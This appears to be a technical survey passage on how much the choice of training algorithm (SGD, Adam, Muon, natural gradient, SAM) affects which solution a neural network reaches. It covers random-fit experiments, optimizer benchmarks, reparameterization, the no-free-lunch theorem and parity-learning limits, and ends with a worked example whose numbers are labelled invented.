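A learning algorithm can explain a network's later behavior only if it influences which solution training reaches. Four rival explanations give it a smaller role. The architecture may make most networks that fit the training data perform well, or careful tuning may remove the differences between optimizers. A change to the model may have the same effects as an optimizer, or large models may learn similar representations regardless of how they are trained.

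### Guessing the weights

The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize fill far more of weight space than those that don't. If so, almost any method that fits the data would find settings that generalize, and SGD's implicit bias would add little.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this idea in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by training networks without gradients. In their simplest method, guess and check, they drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and kept the network only if it classified all the training images correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and had to fit only 2 to 32 images from two classes of digits or photographs, so they could fit those images perfectly and still fail on new ones. Among networks with similar training losses, computed after normalizing the weights, the guessed ones did about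 as well on new images as those trained with SGD.

The training sets were small because guessing is slow. If random networks labeled images no better than a coin toss, about one in 4.3 billion would label all 32 images correctly.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling on a much larger training set. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each set of answers to 100 test images appeared. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide random networks, to estimate how often random sampling would produce the same answers.

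There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling. Adam and three related optimizers gave similar results. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had found an earlier sign of this agreement in networks that learned simple logical functions.

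*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that random fits can generalize when a much smaller network explains the data. A large network can imitate the small one in a huge number of ways, and these imitations make up most of the space of fits. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $wdWD$, where $w$ and $d$ are the small network's width and depth, and $W$ and $D$ are the large one's. For a small network of width 10 and depth 2 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, this product is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error of random fits, so it doesn't show that they do as well as trained networks.

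### What SGD adds to a random fit

The agreement Chiang and colleagues found between SGD and guessing depended on a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce very large scores, so once every training image is classified correctly, the gradient is tiny and SGD nearly stops. With these weights and 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect this network's predictions.

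Peleg and Hein also continued training the guessed networks with SGD, and nearly all of them improved. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guessing. Deeper networks tended to do worse with guessing, and often with SGD too, so the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues note in slides on their work that SGD does much better than guessing if one doesn't first sort the networks by loss.

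These experiments used at most 32 training images. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as those trained with SGD, or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied training sets of sizes in between. It restricted weights to +1 or −1 and used a sampling method from physics to estimate the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data. The table shows results for its smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Gradient training" uses the whole training set at each step, and the last column is the error of random fits divided by that of gradient training.

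| Task and number of training images | Random fits | Gradient training | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the dataset grows. It does shrink in percentage points, but that gap has to narrow as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage shrank on clothing images and grew on digits. With small batches, the ratio fell on both tasks, from about 1.6 to 1.4. The trend depends on the measure and the batch size, and 600 images are too few to show whether the advantage eventually disappears.

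Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. Roughly, the entries of a product of very wide random matrices become independent, so the measured part carries no information about the rest. But with a linear network and suitable normalization, guessing becomes perfect as depth increases, because a product of many random matrices has one dominant direction, which makes it close to low rank. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

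The volume hypothesis allows the learning algorithm to matter even where randomly sampled networks that fit the training data match SGD on average. Mingard and colleagues use volume to explain why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. In their experiments, changing Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, a much larger difference than that between SGD and random sampling. When they randomized 20% of the training labels, the error was 13.4% after gradient training and 5.8% with random sampling. They also treated two networks as the same if they gave the same 100 answers, but such networks can still differ in sharpness or in how much they forget later.

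### Tuning every optimizer fairly

Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam and similar optimizers generalize worse than SGD. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this result when only the initial learning rate was tuned. All four optimizers in the comparison reached nearly the same test error when the momentum and Adam's stability constant $\varepsilon$ were tuned as well.

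One reason is that Adam includes SGD with momentum as a limiting case. If $\sqrt v$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1,000, Adam's divisor $\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon$ varies by only 0.1%, so every weight gets almost the same scaling. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than SGD with momentum. However, a search over $\varepsilon$ can choose a value large enough to nearly remove the rescaling that makes Adam different, so equal errors after such a search don't show that Adam with its usual $\varepsilon$ reaches the same kind of solution as SGD.

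For language models, tuning accounts for most of the speedup that developers of new optimizers have claimed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Earlier papers had claimed speeds of 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW baseline could make it twice as fast.

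No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, so AdamW needed about 10% more text to reach the same loss. Muon was best with less text per parameter, but Kron and Soap, which also use non-diagonal preconditioners, overtook it at 160 tokens per parameter. In another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, two optimizers without such preconditioners beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the benchmarks to batch size.

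Optimizers that match in speed or accuracy may still leave different hidden properties in the networks they train, and the benchmark measured only loss and accuracy. When Vlassis and colleagues quantized trained models, the larger Muon models lost far more accuracy than AdamW models with the same validation loss. Cortesi and colleagues tuned SGD, Adam and Muon separately and still got models that made different forecasts with nearly equal errors. If the best optimizers differ in speed by only about 10%, such differences could matter more to a developer than speed.

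Fair tuning makes it harder to tell which part of the algorithm produced a property. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimizer based on the sign of an averaged gradient, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW. Well-tuned Lion and AdamW networks would therefore differ in weight decay as well as in the update rule. The learning rate alone can also change sharpness. Weight decay and learning rate are part of the learning algorithm, so the tuning objection mainly weakens claims about the update rule.

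### Getting the same effect by rewriting the model

Instead of changing the optimizer, one can write the model's weights in a different form. Suppose each weight $\theta$ is the square of another number $\phi$, and gradient descent with very small steps adjusts $\phi$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-2\phi\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\phi\,\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-4\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

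The speed of $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta$ itself. At the same slope, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times slower than a weight of 1, and a weight of zero never moves.

In the earlier regression example, where the weights must satisfy $2\theta_1+\theta_2=5$, this produces a sparse solution, in which some weights stay near zero. The slope for $\theta_1$ is always twice the slope for $\theta_2$, so the logarithm of $\theta_1$ grows twice as fast. If both weights start at 0.01, then $\theta_1/0.01=(\theta_2/0.01)^2$ throughout training. Solving this together with $2\theta_1+\theta_2=5$ gives the third row below.

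| Training method | Final weights | Prediction for the new input $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on $\theta$ | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Sign descent on $\theta$ | 1.67 and 1.67 | 0 |
| Gradient descent on $\phi$, starting from $\theta=0.01$ | 2.42 and 0.16 | 2.27 |
| Gradient descent on $\phi$, starting from $\theta=0.0001$ | 2.49 and 0.02 | 2.48 |

As the starting weights shrink, the solution approaches $(2.5, 0)$, which uses only one weight. The data, the loss and the set of functions the architecture can represent with positive weights are the same in every row.

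Powerpropagation (Schwarz et al., 2021) uses the more general form $\theta=\phi|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$ with $\alpha>1$, which also allows negative weights. The same calculation gives a speed proportional to $|\theta|^{\beta}$ with $\beta=2-2/\alpha$. Pascanu and colleagues used the same preconditioner, $\mathrm{diag}(|\theta|^\beta)$, to illustrate an optimizer designed for sparsity. They call the two methods equivalent, but this is exact only for very small steps. For example, if $\alpha=2$ and the learning rate times the slope is 0.25, a gradient step on $\phi$ turns a weight of 1 into 0.25, while the corresponding preconditioned step turns it into 0.

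The rival view is therefore right that sparsity need not come from the optimizer. But the effect of rewriting the model depends on the optimizer. With Adam, all values of $\phi$ move at about the same speed, so a weight of 0.01 moves only 10 times slower than a weight of 1, instead of 100 times. This fits Pascanu and colleagues' account that Powerpropagation loses much of its benefit with ordinary Adam and needs a modified optimizer.

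Not every optimizer is equivalent to gradient descent on rewritten weights. That method multiplies the original gradient by a matrix that depends only on the current weights. To reproduce sign descent, the matrix would have to send both $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ to multiples of $(1,1)$. It would then send every gradient to a multiple of $(1,1)$, including $(1,-1)$, which sign descent leaves unchanged. No single rewriting can therefore reproduce sign descent for all training data. Adam's preconditioner, unlike this matrix, also depends on past gradients.

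### Whether large models come to represent the world alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks converge toward a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, objective and data. It argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger models are more likely to find them, and that a bias toward simple solutions narrows the choice further. If so, differences between learning algorithms might fade as models improve.

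To compare two models, Huh and colleagues looked at which examples each model treats as similar. For example, if each model picks the ten images closest to a given image and the two lists share four, the score for that image is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to each other than those that performed poorly. Better language models were also more similar to vision models. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, and they left open whether this indicates strong agreement or a large remaining difference.

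Later work supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall geometry. Examples still had similar neighbors across models, but the distances between them differed.

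Two networks can place the same inputs near each other and still differ in many hidden properties. For example, rescaling a network's layers can change the curvature of its loss without changing which inputs are neighbors. Nearly all the models in these comparisons also learned by gradient descent or a close relative, so their similarity can't show that other learning algorithms would produce similar models.

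Further training can also undo the agreement. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning changed the relations between neighboring texts far more than reinforcement learning did. The models therefore ended up with different representations despite a shared starting point and similar accuracy on mathematics.

### How much room the rivals leave

Architecture and data can leave their own hidden properties in a network alongside those left by the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss and found that width, activation function and the statistics of the data each changed how updates were distributed over the network, as did the strength of Adam's rescaling.

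The volume hypothesis leaves the least room for the learning algorithm to explain why networks generalize at all, at least where data are plentiful, but it has little bearing on forgetting or compression. Fair tuning removes most of the large speed differences between optimizers, while the differences after quantization have appeared even at equal loss. Under the equivalence argument, the algorithm still has its influence, but that influence depends on how the model is written. Convergence is the least tested of the four rival explanations, because a direct test would have to vary the learning algorithm in large models while holding the architecture and data fixed.

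## Predicting which tasks a learning algorithm suits

Tuning and architecture changes remove only some of the differences between learning algorithms, so developers would like to know in advance which algorithm suits a task. Some predictions rest on theorems proving that a method cannot learn a certain kind of task under stated assumptions, and tuning does not help where those assumptions hold. Most of what researchers know about optimizers is weaker than that. For instance, Muon's poor results after quantization are an observed tendency that a different architecture may reverse.

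### The no free lunch theorem

The best-known limit applies to every learning algorithm. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and each has the label 0 or 1. An algorithm $A$ sees the labels of the inputs in a training set $S$ and predicts the rest. Let $\text{err}_A(f,S)$ be the share of the unseen inputs that it gets wrong when the true labeling is $f$. If every possible labeling is equally likely, then for every algorithm and every training set that leaves out at least one input,

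$$\mathbb E_f\,[\text{err}_A(f,S)]=\tfrac12.$$

Wolpert and Schaffer published more general versions in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with $|Y|$ possible labels, the expected error is $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$, or 90% for ten classes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the proof with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. For someone who has tried six kinds, there are four possible labelings of the other two. Whatever they predict, both predictions are right under one labeling, only one is right under two labelings, and neither is right under the fourth. The average error across the four labelings is therefore one half for any algorithm, even one that predicts the opposite of every pattern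 in the data.

If Adam beats SGD on some labelings, SGD must beat Adam by the same total amount on the others. No algorithm is best over all tasks, and nobody can justify choosing one over another without assuming something about the task.

The theorem has little bearing on the tasks people care about, because it treats all labelings as equally likely. Each unseen label is then an independent coin toss, so the training labels contain no information about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. At most about two in a million random bit strings have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The labels of real datasets are far more compressible, and trained networks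 can compress them.

Goldblum and colleagues also turned data tables, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. Although the data had no spatial structure, the networks generalized well enough for the team to prove useful bounds on their error. One algorithm can therefore suit many real tasks, and an advantage on one of them doesn't have to make it worse at another.

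In another version of the theorem, which does not average over tasks, every learner has some task on which it very probably does badly while another learner succeeds perfectly. Using this result in practice requires knowing which tasks those are.

### When preconditioning lowers the error

In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) worked out which linear regression tasks favor which preconditioner. They compared gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, here the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs. Among the weights $\theta$ that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent started from zero reaches those with the smallest Euclidean length, while natural gradient descent reaches those with the smallest $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$, which is the average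 squared output on new inputs.

The expected error on new inputs has two parts. Variance is the error from fitting random noise in the training labels, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging that noise away.

The earlier example with two weights and one training example, which maps $(2,1)$ to 5, shows both parts. Suppose the two input features are independent, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. Natural gradient descent then divides the first entry of the gradient by 4, so it moves along $(0.5,1)$ and ends at $(1.25,2.5)$. Gradient descent ends at $(2,1)$. If the true weights are $\theta^*$, the expected squared error on new inputs is $4(\theta_1-\theta_1^*)^2+(\theta_2-\theta_2^*)^2$.

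| | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Bias if the true weights are $(2,1)$ | 0 | 4.5 |
| Bias if the true weights are $(5/3,5/3)$ | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Bias if the true weights are $(1,3)$ | 8 | 0.5 |
| Variance if the label noise has variance 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

Natural gradient descent has the lower variance because it fits the noise with the change that least affects outputs on new inputs. Amari and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the numbers of weights and examples are both large. With $\gamma$ weights per example and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of any preconditioner in their class is at least $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, and natural gradient descent reaches this minimum. In the second row of the table, it does better than gradient descent once the noise variance exceeds about 2.8.

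Natural gradient descent also has an advantage when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights can represent the target. The part of the target that the model cannot express acts like extra label noise. The paper proves this for targets that depend partly on features missing from the model's input.

The bias depends on the target. Gradient descent does better if the true weights are similar in size, and natural gradient descent does better if the target relies mostly on the features that vary least, as with $(1,3)$. The preconditioner with the lowest bias has to match the sizes of the true weights, which training is supposed to find. Amari and colleagues describe this as a no-free-lunch result for preconditioners.

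They then tested whether the same factors matter in neural networks by training a small network to imitate the outputs of another network, the teacher, on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they added noise to the teacher's outputs, error grew faster with gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. As they made the teacher harder for the small network to represent, by enlarging it and training it for longer, natural gradient descent eventually did better. It also did better when the teacher depended on the directions in weight space that least affected the small network's outputs. All three trends matched the linear theory.

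The theory does not cover Adam or most other adaptive optimizers. The advantage also requires a good estimate of the Fisher matrix for the whole population of inputs, which the team estimated using up to 100,000 unlabeled images. In linear regression, a Fisher matrix computed from the training examples alone leads to the same solution as gradient descent. The comparison also assumes training to nearly zero error, and stopping early can favor gradient descent.

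### What a network can represent and what training can reach

In Amari and colleagues' linear model, every algorithm reaches a perfect fit. For other tasks, training does not find weights that solve the task, even though they exist. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that a learning algorithm can reach. They suggest recurrent networks as an example, which can in principle carry out any computation, but gradients that vanish over long sequences may keep training from finding some of the necessary weights.

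There are proofs of such a gap for parity, the task of deciding whether a chosen subset of bits has an odd sum. If we write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. For two bits,

$$x_1x_2=|x_1+x_2|-1,$$

and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value. For a subset of $k$ bits, $k+1$ ReLU units are enough, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note.

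The difficulty is finding the subset. With $d$ bits there are $2^d$ possible targets, and any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$. Under the squared error, the gradient depends on the target $h$ only through the average

$$\mathbb E_x\,[h(x)\,\nabla_w p_w(x)].$$

Because the targets are uncorrelated, the squared lengths of these averages sum over all targets to at most $G^2$, the mean squared length of $\nabla_w p_w(x)$. The variance of the gradient across targets is therefore at most $G^2/2^d$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved this for any collection of uncorrelated targets and for several losses in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017).

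For 30 bits, switching from one target to another typically changes the gradient by no more than about $G/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or $G/33{,}000$. The random error in an average over $n$ examples is roughly $G/\sqrt n$, so a batch would need about a billion examples for the change to stand out from the error. In the team's experiment, a network that could represent every parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

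The bound holds for any differentiable network, so a larger one does not help. Adam, Muon and Shampoo compute their steps from the same gradients, so they have no additional information about the target. Because the same argument applies to the loss itself, evolution strategies that compare average rewards over many examples should have the same problem.

Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving systems of linear equations, has no such problem. If we write the bits as 0 and 1 and let $v_i$ be 1 when bit $i$ belongs to the subset, each example gives one equation in which sums count only as odd or even. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. Then

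$$v_1+v_2=1,\qquad v_2+v_3=1,\qquad v_1+v_2+v_3=0.$$

The first and third equations give $v_3=1$, and then $v_2=0$ and $v_1=1$, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%.

Gaussian elimination can learn parity only if the labels are correct, since a single wrong equation can spoil the answer. For noisy labels, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that is faster than an exponential search but still far slower than elimination. Gradient methods are therefore at their greatest disadvantage when the labels are correct.

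### When SGD escapes the parity limit

The bound applies to gradients averaged over all inputs. A gradient from a single example can reveal the example itself. Abbe and Sandon (2020) used this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* to build networks in which SGD carries out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

Larger batches make it harder for SGD to use individual examples, because each of $b$ examples contributes only $1/b$ of the average gradient, and rounding can hide such a small contribution. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) considered gradients rounded to multiples of $\rho$. If $b\rho<1/8$, SGD can simulate any method that learns from examples. With $\rho=0.001$, this allows batches of up to 124. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, where $n$ is the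 number of input bits, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. Such algorithms see only approximate averages over the data and cannot learn parities efficiently.

These constructions start from weights that already encode another algorithm, which nobody does in practice. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved that ordinary SGD, with one example per step and no artificial noise, cannot efficiently train two-layer networks to learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous relatives of parity. The useful part of each gradient is so weak that the weights move almost like a random walk and hardly align with the relevant direction. The proof requires that rare, very large gradients do not dominate. They also describe problems on which the statistical query model underestimates what SGD can learn, so a lower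 bound in that model does not always reliably predict that SGD will fail.

The starting weights can matter even when nothing else changes. Shoshani and Shamir proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights needs exponentially many steps to learn even one fixed parity of many bits. Their proof uses a linear loss and adds random noise to each step. But Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that starting weights of $+1$ and $-1$ make the parity of all $d$ bits efficiently learnable. Each disagreement in sign between a weight and its bit lowers $w^\top x$ by 2, so this sum determines the number of disagreements, and whether that number is odd or even determines the parity. With Gaussian weights, the sum doesn't give a simple count.

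Parities of a few bits are also easier, since there are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), several ordinary architectures learned such parities within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the weights had been moving toward the right bits throughout. Someone who judged the method by its early loss would have wrongly concluded that it didn't suit the task.

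Training data that show intermediate steps can remove the difficulty of learning parity. The parity of eight bits can be computed as seven parities of two values each, and 30 input bits form only 435 pairs. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. Such training depends on clean data. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), the share of corrupted examples it tolerates shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ for a parity of $k$ bits.

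*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that an ordinary network trained with SGD learned even noisy parity when the training used a curriculum or a mixture of answers of different lengths. The prediction that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore too broad. An accurate prediction has to specify the starting weights, batch size, numerical precision and training data.

### A worked choice of training method

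Theorems of this kind don't cover most practical choices, so a team has to rely on measured tendencies. Suppose a team is deciding whether to pretrain a language model with AdamW throughout or switch to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) for the last phase. After pretraining, it will fine-tune the model on customer questions, then on code, and finally round its weights to four bits.

The most relevant property is how much later training will raise the pretraining loss, rather than sharpness in general. A team can estimate this by running short trial fine-tunings with the optimizer it plans to use and testing the resulting models on the pretraining data.

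The trials should include both tasks in sequence. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two changes in the weights and $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, the approximation used earlier for forgetting gives a total rise of

$$\tfrac12\Delta_1^\top H\Delta_1+\tfrac12\Delta_2^\top H\Delta_2+\Delta_1^\top H\Delta_2.$$

If each fine-tuning alone would raise the loss by 0.05, the two together raise it by 0.10 when the last term is zero, and by 0.20 when both changes are identical. If the second change exactly reverses the first, the old loss does not rise, but the model also loses what it learned from the customer questions, so the team should track performance on that task too.

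Rounding errors probably have little to do with the direction of fine-tuning, so the team can add their effect separately as a first estimate. The numbers below are invented.

| Pretraining loss | AdamW | AdamW, then SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the later steps | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Rise after both trial fine-tunings | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Rise from trial rounding | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Predicted final loss | 3.22 | 3.14 |

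The team would choose AdamW based on pretraining loss alone, but these measurements favor SAM by 0.08. They would favor AdamW if rounding raised the SAM model's loss by 0.16 instead of 0.06. The team should also keep AdamW if the SAM model learns the new tasks less well, or if the predicted gap is no larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same method.

The team can test this prediction on small models before relying on it. It would write down the expected winner and what result would change its mind, run the full sequence on several pairs of models, and compare them at equal performance on the new tasks. Even if the prediction succeeds on small models, it may not hold at full size.

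Writing the prediction down before comparing the models matters because it is easy to find an explanation afterwards. Suppose the team measures ten unrelated properties, none of which affects the outcome. Each has an even chance of favoring the model that won, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will. If the team instead names one property in advance and tests it on ten independent pairs of models, luck alone would produce nine or more correct predictions only about 1% of the time.

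Amari and colleagues came close to such a test. Their linear theory specified which way each factor should shift the comparison between optimizers, and they then varied those factors in networks. However, they designed the tasks to vary exactly these factors and published the theory and experiments together. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a prediction by calculating training labels that should cause little forgetting and then training on them.

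No one seems to have published a test of the full sequence of two fine-tunings followed by compression. Shampoo would be an interesting optimizer to test. Small networks trained with it forgot less in Pascanu and colleagues' experiments, and language models trained with it kept the most accuracy after four-bit rounding in the comparison by Vlassis and colleagues. If both results hold for the same model, Shampoo should beat AdamW over the whole sequence. A team could test that prediction on small models before committing to a full pretraining run.
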